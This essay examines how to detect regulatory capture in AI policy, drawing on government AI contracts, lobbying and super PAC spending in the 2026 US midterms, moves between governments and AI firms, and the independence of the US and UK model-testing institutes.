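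A contract's price can also be a poor guide to its importance. Later in 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that agencies could use OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for a year for $1. Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents and xAI its Grok models for 42 cents. These deals are worth very little in dollars, but they could prove more important than a large contract if agencies build their work around one model and find it expensive to switch. Four companies offering almost the same price also looks like ordinary competition for a new customer, so the renewals will be more informative than the first deals.

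Contract databases don't include every arrangement between governments and firms. In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that set out plans to cooperate but didn't commit the government to buy anything. The clearest favours to individual firms that year went to chip makers, which AI developers depend on. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. These deals should be counted as favours because officials negotiated them with particular companies, even though the companies gave something in return.

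These American deals spread business among several large developers, which is some evidence that no single developer has captured federal AI buying. But there are too few deals to rule out favouritism towards the group. A score that only compares the winners with each other can't detect a favour they all share, such as a contract term that no smaller company could meet or a liability exemption for every frontier developer. To detect shared favours, the comparison has to include the firms that officials left out.

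### When only a few firms can do the work

In AI, the most likely cause of a false alarm is a shortage of capable suppliers. If only three developers can run a powerful model on a classified military network, the concentration score can't fall below 0.333, however fairly officials choose. A single bid may mean that nobody else could do the work, and repeated awards to the same developer may mean that its model is better.

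Fazekas and Tóth tried to avoid this problem by leaving out markets with fewer than three winners over the four years. They also left out buyers that had awarded fewer than three contracts in the previous 12 months, since inexperience can look like corruption. Many purchases of frontier models might not pass these filters. An observer who applied the Hungarian index to them would treat a shortage of suppliers as a sign of corruption.

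A better check uses the reasoning of the Tunisian study. Suppose Tavrin wins 30% of what banks and hospitals spend on AI models, and 30% of government spending where an independent panel scores the bids, but 75% where a minister's office chooses the supplier. A better model should help Tavrin with every customer, so quality alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The minister's contracts may have special requirements, such as work on secret networks, so the observer would need to compare them with similar contracts in which politicians had less say.

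The requirements also need checking. If a tender specifies a feature that only Tavrin offers, the observer can ask whether the agency uses it and whether other governments manage without it. The observer can also look at what the agency does when a competitor's model catches up. A captured agency is more likely than a fair one to renew the contract or rewrite the requirements instead of reconsidering its supplier.

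A shortage of qualified bidders may result from an earlier favour. Tavrin, for example, may be the only qualified bidder because officials gave it security clearance two years before they considered anyone else. Each later contract could then be reasonable even though the original decision was not. The record should therefore include the clearances, trial projects and data access that made a developer eligible.

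### A stock-price test for developers

Fisman's method requires traded shares. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba already have them, and Anthropic has filed to list its shares. The best events to study would be sudden changes in the fortunes of an official with close ties to some developers, such as an unexpected resignation or illness. A new AI law is a worse choice, because it would affect profits even if nobody had received a favour.

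The observer should rate each company's ties before looking at its share price, preferably using outside raters, as Fisman did. The observer should then subtract the movement of the wider market and of other technology shares, and compare companies with strong and weak ties. To check the result, the observer can repeat the comparison on days of bad technology news unrelated to the official. If the companies with strong ties fell just as far on those days, investors were probably reacting to risk in general.

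The effect will tend to be hard to detect in the share prices of large companies with many other businesses. Suppose frontier AI makes up 5% of a company's value, and an official's departure reduces the value of its AI business by 10%. The company's shares should fall by only 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily movements. Shares in a company that only develops models would fall by the full 10%. New listings of such companies would therefore make the test more sensitive, although a newly listed company has too short a trading history to show how its shares normally move.

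The small number of companies is a harder problem. Fisman's study covered 79, but only a handful of listed companies develop frontier models. Including their chip suppliers and data-centre partners would enlarge the sample, but those firms have political ties of their own. An observer would need to study several events and should still expect uncertain results. Finding no gap would be weak evidence against capture, especially where power is so dispersed that no single official's departure matters much.

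## Reading lobbying, election spending and job moves

While contracts and share prices can show who gained from a government's decisions, records of lobbying, election spending and job moves show what firms did to gain influence. These records can reveal special access to officials, but they rarely show that an official would otherwise have decided differently.

### What each record shows and hides

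Companies that employ federal lobbyists in the United States must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they lobbied on, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its lobbyists met members of both houses and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Companies don't have to disclose which officials they met, when, or what they asked for, so a company that supports a bill and one that opposes it could file identical reports.

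An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying generally doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can visit a senator without appearing in the lobbying record. Companies also don't break down their spending by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, but some of that money may have paid for work on other subjects.

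The EU's transparency register has more detail about meetings than about money. Organisations must register before they can meet commissioners or senior officials, and the Commission publishes a list of those meetings. Companies estimate their own lobbying costs once a year, in broad bands, so a burst of spending during one negotiation won't stand out. The register doesn't cover lobbying of national ministries, even though member states vote on EU laws.

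In US federal elections, super PACs must name their donors and report which candidates they spent money to support or oppose. Voters can't see the original donor when the money passes through a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, because the super PAC names only the nonprofit. A super PAC's spending can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. State elections have separate filings, which national totals often omit.

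### Federal lobbying by company

Meta and Alphabet spend far more on federal lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic do:

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $3.6 million |
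| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |

The first-quarter figures appear in Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* and the second-quarter figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Both groups criticize the industry, but the figures come from the companies' own disclosures. Amazon, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

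*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia that quarter at $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. Because the totals differ, figures from the two groups shouldn't go into the same trend line.

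Issue One notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years ago. The rapid growth of their lobbying fits the pattern of newcomers buying access in the post-communist surveys, but it doesn't show that they now have more influence than Meta or Alphabet. Meta's lead in lobbying doesn't show that it has the most influence over AI rules either, because it also lobbies on issues such as child safety and privacy.

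### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The Brockmans' gift was personal, so it is inaccurate to call the network OpenAI's. According to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a staff revolt at OpenAI. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Its backers argue that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China.

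The rival network, Public First, wants binding safety rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PACs. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections. Such a restriction has limited effect. For example, a nonprofit that receives $20 million for policy education and $10 million from other donors with no conditions could pay for all its education work with the restricted gift and spend the other $10 million on elections. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post story, that Public First Action gave $3 million to a super PAC that supported a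 congressional candidate in New York. That money may not have come from Anthropic, but outsiders can't check.

A third set of groups campaigned against candidates they saw as too close to the AI industry. The main ones are Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI company employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helps lead. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

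Meta concentrated on state elections. It set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Of this, $45 million was for the American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, and $20 million was for a committee in California. Meta also set up Forge the Future to support Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow to support Democrats. States have written many of the American rules on AI, so these committees matter, but anyone who looks only at congressional races will miss most of their spending.

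Estimates of AI-related election spending vary because trackers include different committees and count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, including gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending on particular congressional candidates at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the side that wants light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards.

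Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The filings on congressional races contradict this, but they don't show which side spent more overall. Leading the Future received $75 million from its three largest gifts and had just over $20 million left in the bank. Even if all of the $27.9 million was its own spending, about $27 million went on something other than reported support for or opposition to candidates. Staff and general advertising about AI could account for it.

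### The New York primary

The two main networks' largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that imposes safety duties on frontier developers. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. Earle attributes $10 million to groups linked to Anthropic. In all three accounts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future.

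Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat didn't replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Lasher had the endorsement of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, for whom he had once worked. The result doesn't show whether Bores would have won without the advertisements against him. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...".

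### A change of tactics, and the November results

By late October the networks had become much more cautious. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on competitive races, but that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, and reported $34 million in cash. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

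Unpopularity may be only part of the explanation. Leading the Future told Axios that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition. A network seeking such a coalition has good reason to support safe incumbents in both parties, since they are very likely to keep their seats.

The Democrats won control of Congress in November. The groups' records were:

| Group | General-election result |
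|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost in the South Carolina Senate race, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st; won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th |
| Public First | Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California; four Republicans lost and one won |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |

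Leading the Future spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive race. Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in the federal record. The Republican, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The two main networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

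Gage warns against giving the third camp too much credit for its eleven wins. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is counted twice because both groups opposed him, and nearly all the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Party probably mattered more than AI money in Public First's results too, since its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, even though the same network supported them for the same reasons.

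Voters' own explanations don't settle the matter either. In one poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that more people cited other factors, such as the cost of living and government corruption.

### The cryptocurrency precedent

Leading the Future's strategy resembles that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. In 2024 Fairshake helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and took credit for his loss. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted, the GENIUS Act, which covers digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar. The new president wanted it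 too, so its passage doesn't show how much the election money contributed.

Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate in 2024, but such figures show little, because a committee can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, notes that 82% of the candidates endorsed by a Coinbase-linked group that year already had at least a 75% chance of winning. For 2026 Fairshake claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported losing candidates. Brown won a Senate seat despite the $64 million the industry spent to keep him out.

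Fairshake's reputation after 2024 therefore rested partly on races it could hardly have lost. That reputation can still affect legislators who believe in it, and White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from legislators' fear of the group.

### Whether the money changed policy

Spending is an attempt to gain influence, and even a large attempt can fail. A donor may also choose a candidate who already agrees with them and would have voted the same way without the money. A company with excellent access to officials may spend little because it doesn't need to spend more. The amount spent is therefore weak evidence for or against capture.

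The evidence that campaign money buys votes in Congress is thin. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes. In roughly three-quarters of them, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes the wrong way. There is better evidence that money buys access to officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local campaign donors. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when their office had been told.

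Both works concern donations to candidates, which have legal limits. A super PAC can spend millions on one race, so it could have a larger effect, and it can also threaten legislators. Deterrence is the more plausible danger in AI policy because it costs so little. If fifty legislators each fear being targeted as Bores was, a single campaign of about $8 million might influence all of them. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donates to candidates open to AI regulation, told Axios that he got involved because he worried that politicians would feel unable to speak. Leading the Future could use the money it didn't spend in 2026 for the same purpose in 2028.

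Legislators are still introducing AI bills, however. POGO cites a count of at least 99 related to AI in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. This count doesn't show whether the threat worked, since a legislator can easily introduce a bill that has no chance, or quietly drop its strongest clause. A better test would compare legislators in safe and competitive seats before and after the New York primary. If the threat worked, those in competitive seats should have sponsored fewer strong AI bills afterwards, or withdrawn support from existing ones. The November results may since have weakened any such effect.

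When rival networks both spend on elections, each limits what the other can achieve. A legislator whom Leading the Future attacks can now hope for help from Public First. This is close to the competition for influence that Hellman and Kaufmann recommend. The two networks disagree on substantive questions, including whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, so it would be wrong to treat them as one lobby.

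They could nevertheless crowd out everyone else. Both depend heavily on people who profit from the growth of AI, and neither has much reason to fund causes such as making developers buy licences for all their training data. Issue One found that 31 lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented two or more of six large technology and AI companies. Critics whom Earle quotes also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that burden its competitors, but the clauses it asks for are stronger evidence of this than its donations.

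Exclusion is far from complete, since Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million, partly from unions and workers whose interests differ from the companies'. An observer could look for joint exclusion by listing the proposals that both main networks oppose or ignore, then checking whether those proposals get hearings and votes as often as proposals with a rich sponsor.

### What lobbyists sell

When a company hires a former official, it may be paying for knowledge or for access to friends. The two are hard to separate because the same person usually brings both. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates them by studying American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator and how their revenue changed when that senator left office.

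When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist with a personal connection to that senator still knows just as much about tax law and Senate procedure, but the connection loses much of its value. Blanes i Vidal and co-authors found that these lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average, immediately and for a long time. The fall was larger when the departing senator had more seniority or sat on more powerful committees, as one would expect if clients were paying for access.

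The remaining 76% may partly reflect lobbyists' other friends in Congress, so it doesn't measure expertise. Clients may also have been paying some of the lost revenue for knowledge of how that senator thought. The study measured what clients paid, so it can't show that the access changed any law. It is still much better evidence than a list of former officials on a company's payroll, which gives no way to distinguish connections from expertise.

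### Moves between governments and AI companies

People have moved in both directions, under governments of different parties:

| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Cédric O | French digital minister under President Macron | Co-founding adviser and shareholder, Mistral |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, under President Biden | Anthropic |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term | Board of Anthropic |
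| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term | President of Meta |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor, Conservative | OpenAI |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister, Conservative | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, under Biden |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute |
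| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm | White House AI adviser in Trump's second term |

Cédric O's move from government to Mistral gives the most reason for concern because it overlapped with negotiations over a specific law, the EU's AI Act. O left the government in 2022 and helped found Mistral in 2023. That June he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 business figures criticised the European Parliament's draft of the Act. In September the French government appointed him to its committee on generative AI, although he held shares in Mistral. Two months later France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding duties for foundation models, as Mistral wanted.

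This sequence shows a close tie, a financial interest and a decision that suited the company, but not that O caused the decision. France had wanted a strong national AI industry for years, and Germany, where O had never been a minister, took the same position. Records of his contacts with ministers that autumn, or French position papers from before Mistral existed, would be better evidence of whether he influenced the decision than his career is.

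The reasoning behind the Senate study can help with other cases. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025, after the administration she had served left office, so her White House connections were worth less than a year earlier. That makes expertise a more likely reason for hiring her. Liddell and Powell McCormick took up their roles in 2026, when Trump was back in power and their connections were worth more. But Liddell had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Powell McCormick a senior banker at Goldman Sachs, so both had more to offer than connections.

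Moves into government need a different check. A public institute that tests frontier models needs people who have built them, and most of those people have worked for a developer. An observer should check whether they still own shares in their former employer, take part in decisions about it, or treat its competitors differently. Officials may also favour a company they hope to join later, and no register records that hope.

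Some executives advise a government without leaving their companies. Issue One reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Andreessen is also one of Leading the Future's largest donors, so he can try to influence AI policy both as a government adviser and through elections. His appointment and donations are public, but his advice may not be.

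## Testing whether officials depend on developers for facts and ideas

Officials can come to favour an industry even if no company pays, threatens or hires them. They may have no source of information besides the industry, share a background with its staff, or respect its engineers too much to doubt them. Lobbying registers and campaign filings don't record this kind of influence, and officials may not notice it themselves. It matters mainly for judging whether a decision would have been different without the industry, which is already the hardest question in the test for lawful capture.

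### Officials who share the industry's outlook

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that left Citibank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

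The regulators who made such decisions may have sincerely believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Kwak (2014) doesn't assume that anyone bought the decisions. He asks why regulators' beliefs so often suited the banks in the years before the 2007–08 crisis. Part of his answer is cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions through their dealings with it. They tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of high status, and adopt the views of people in their social circle.

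Kwak supports this with experiments, including one in which people gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders. Other studies found similar favouritism even when the researchers had formed the groups at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak also describes a visit that staff of a new consumer protection agency made to a large financial institution in 2010. An executive mistook one person in the room for a member of the new agency. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's existing regulator.

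The experiments show that such biases exist, but not that they determined any banking rule. Kwak accepts that proof will be impossible in most cases, because a person's beliefs always have several possible explanations. He also grants that much of the deregulation reflected a defensible view of the public interest at the time. The theory of cultural capture is therefore a good reason to look for dependence on an industry, but it isn't enough by itself to conclude that capture occurred.

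### Too much information, or too little

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how companies can wear down even officials who are determined to resist the industry. American agencies must by law consider public comments, but the law doesn't limit their length. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can keep sending data, letters and follow-up memos for as long as the agency is working on the rule. The agency's staff fall behind, and groups with less money stop reading the file, so they no longer point out its errors. The agency may eventually give way from exhaustion, whether or not the company meant to overwhelm it.

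Suppose Tavrin, the invented developer, submits 2,000 pages on a draft testing rule. A consumer group's only analyst, who can check 25 pages a day, would need 80 working days to check them all. If the public has 60 days to comment, the group will have to respond before its analyst has finished checking the submission.

Tran and colleagues found little sign of information capture in public comments on AI. But that finding covers only part of Wagner's account, since information capture can also happen outside the comment file, through phone calls, meetings and memos.

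Too little information may be the more serious problem in AI. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do and what went wrong in its internal tests. Officials who have never seen those results can't tell what is missing from the developer's account.

### What AI policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors did 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in American government, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and four interviews were with Europeans or Britons. The team did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Wei showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

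| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting AI policy as a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers' reliance on company money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Deference to company executives and engineers |
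| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's pledge to fund candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | A large number of industry comments on one framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing the work of standards bodies |

Agenda-setting, the most common answer, means influencing which problems officials discuss and in what terms. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, a debate that outsiders feel they are bound to lose.

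Most of the experts feared weak or missing regulation, such as an exemption for particular companies, duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer, or self-regulation in place of law. Some also feared lax enforcement, or rules that pursue one goal at the expense of others. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

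Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might well disagree about which outcomes harm the public.

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed any policy. Wei and co-authors didn't choose the experts at random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place almost three years ago, well before the AI super PACs existed, so donations would probably rank higher today.

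### Counting signs of capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts had collected. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only stories from Reuters, which they considered the most reliable source, narrowed these to 181 based on their titles, and took a sample.

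Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the most common mechanisms were disregard for existing laws and contentious interpretations of them. Governments also repeated the industry's arguments, most often that a country must stay competitive. This finding is the closest to cultural capture, but a minister who makes that argument may have believed it before meeting a developer.

Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure the extent of capture, so their total of 249 isn't an estimate of how common it is. Their list includes lobbying and public campaigns, which are often ordinary politics. The choice of articles also strongly affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters.

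Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. The list is a useful reminder of where to look, but these counts don't support the call to treat capture as an emergency.

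### Safety research as a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use the language of safety research to hold off binding rules. Several developers have promised to add safeguards once an evaluation, a test of what a model can do, shows a dangerous level of ability. Such promises are of little use unless the tests are reliable. But when lawmakers propose binding rules, developers say that the science of testing is too young. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of SB 1047, a California bill on powerful models, that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023, when it urged governments to help the science mature.

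Yew and Judge describe this as a loop in which government institutes and company-funded researchers work on better tests, their work makes the voluntary promises more credible, and binding rules seem less urgent. They compare this to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which had reason to rate bonds generously because the banks paid them.

The developers' two positions don't have to conflict, because a company can revise its own testing policy in weeks, while a legislature may take years to correct a law that requires the wrong test. Amodei also saw benefits in pushing companies to develop the science, so he wasn't arguing against all regulation in his letter. Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations fail to protect people. An observer could ask a developer what evidence would make a binding rule acceptable, and see whether the answer changes once that evidence exists.

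### Four checks on a public testing institute

A public institute that tests models can give officials technical facts that don't come from a developer. Its independence depends largely on four things.

1. Can it test a model without the developer's consent? Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and an institute can buy access to most other released models. To test an unreleased model or see internal results, it needs either permission or a legal power. A developer that can withdraw permission has some hold over the institute even if it never threatens to do so.

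2. Who writes the evaluations? Tests that come from the developer will mostly cover risks the developer has already thought of. The institute should also keep some of its own questions secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

3. Who funds the outside experts? One of the people Wei interviewed recalled standing with a small circle of researchers at a conference, all of them very critical of corporate influence. A large share turned out to have had some affiliation with Google DeepMind. Such ties don't make a person's advice wrong. But if every adviser has ties to the same few companies, officials don't have an independent second opinion.

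4. Has the institute published a finding that a developer disliked? This is the most informative check because it concerns what the institute has done, not how it is set up. A lack of such findings is harder to interpret, since the models may have done well or the institute may have reported its concerns in private.

### The US centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. Some newer NIST pages call the centre CAISSI. It has tested unreleased American models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, and NIST says it has assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

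CAISI also writes its own guidance on testing. NIST is taking comments from the public, including developers, until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives the person using it.

CAISI has little money for this work. NIST (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11.0 million and proposes $28.0 million for the 2027 financial year. The think tank IFP puts the current operating budget at $15 million and considers it too small for CAISI's tasks. NIST's figure for a full year is less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, $11 million pays for about 36 people and leaves almost nothing for computing.

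Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He sponsors a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, making it harder for an administration to close or redirect. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed in January that CAISI could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

CAISI has published findings that a developer would not have welcomed. In November 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it reported with its British counterpart that testers had got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. But in June 2026, Republican Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. NIST has since published an assessment of GLM-5.3,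 which Z.ai released in August, so any halt did not permanently cover Chinese models.

Publishing only the faults of foreign models would suit American developers. It would also suit a government that wants the world to use American technology, so an order to do so isn't by itself evidence that a developer asked for it.

The centre's official aims include promotion as well as testing. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) lists support for the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. NIST also tasks the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Kwak's account suggests that staff who see themselves as champions of American AI may find its developers' arguments easier to accept.

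### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has had more resources. It began in 2023 with £100 million of public money, and by 2025 it had over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it too has relied on developers' cooperation to test models before release. In 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful models, but Birhane and colleagues note that the bill has been delayed.

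The institute writes many of its own evaluations and has its own software for running them, Inspect, which makes it less dependent on developers' methods. It has released Inspect publicly, so anyone can use it and check how it works.

Yew and Judge write that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institute money. The institute's core budget comes from the government, but Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business backed the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the institute launched in 2025. Whether this support affects the research depends mostly on who chooses the projects and whether a backer can block publication of the results.

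In May 2024 the institute reported that basic tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five models it had tested, but it did not name the models. Yew and Judge cite reporting that it often withholds its results, and whether companies acted on them, for reasons of security and intellectual property. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to make a model help with a weapon would be dangerous. That danger doesn't justify withholding how long the testers had, whether they could examine the model without its safeguards, or whether the developer fixed what they found. Without those facts, outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests were.

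Like CAISI, the institute works alongside officials whose job is to promote the industry. Its parent department signed the 2025 cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and also wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

Both institutes can check some of what developers tell officials, but they have needed permission from developers to test the most important models before release. This dependence doesn't show that either institute has softened a finding to please a company.

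### When officials need the industry's help

Developers can reply that governments must use their expertise, and that doing so improves the rules. This is largely right, as it is for lobbying in general, and Wei and co-authors call industry participation essential to making policy. The former congressional staffer they interviewed described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. These witnesses mixed useful information with points that served the company, and legislators who refused to hear them would have missed the useful information along with the rest.

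The same staffer said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. A critic could see this as evidence of the industry's influence, especially where companies help fund the experts, while a defender could say that the experts prevented mistakes. Only the details of a particular proposal could show which is right.

Keeping industry out wouldn't make officials neutral. Kwak notes that some critics think environmental groups have captured the US Environmental Protection Agency. AI officials could also absorb the assumptions of safety researchers or civil liberties groups, and an observer should test for this influence in the same way.

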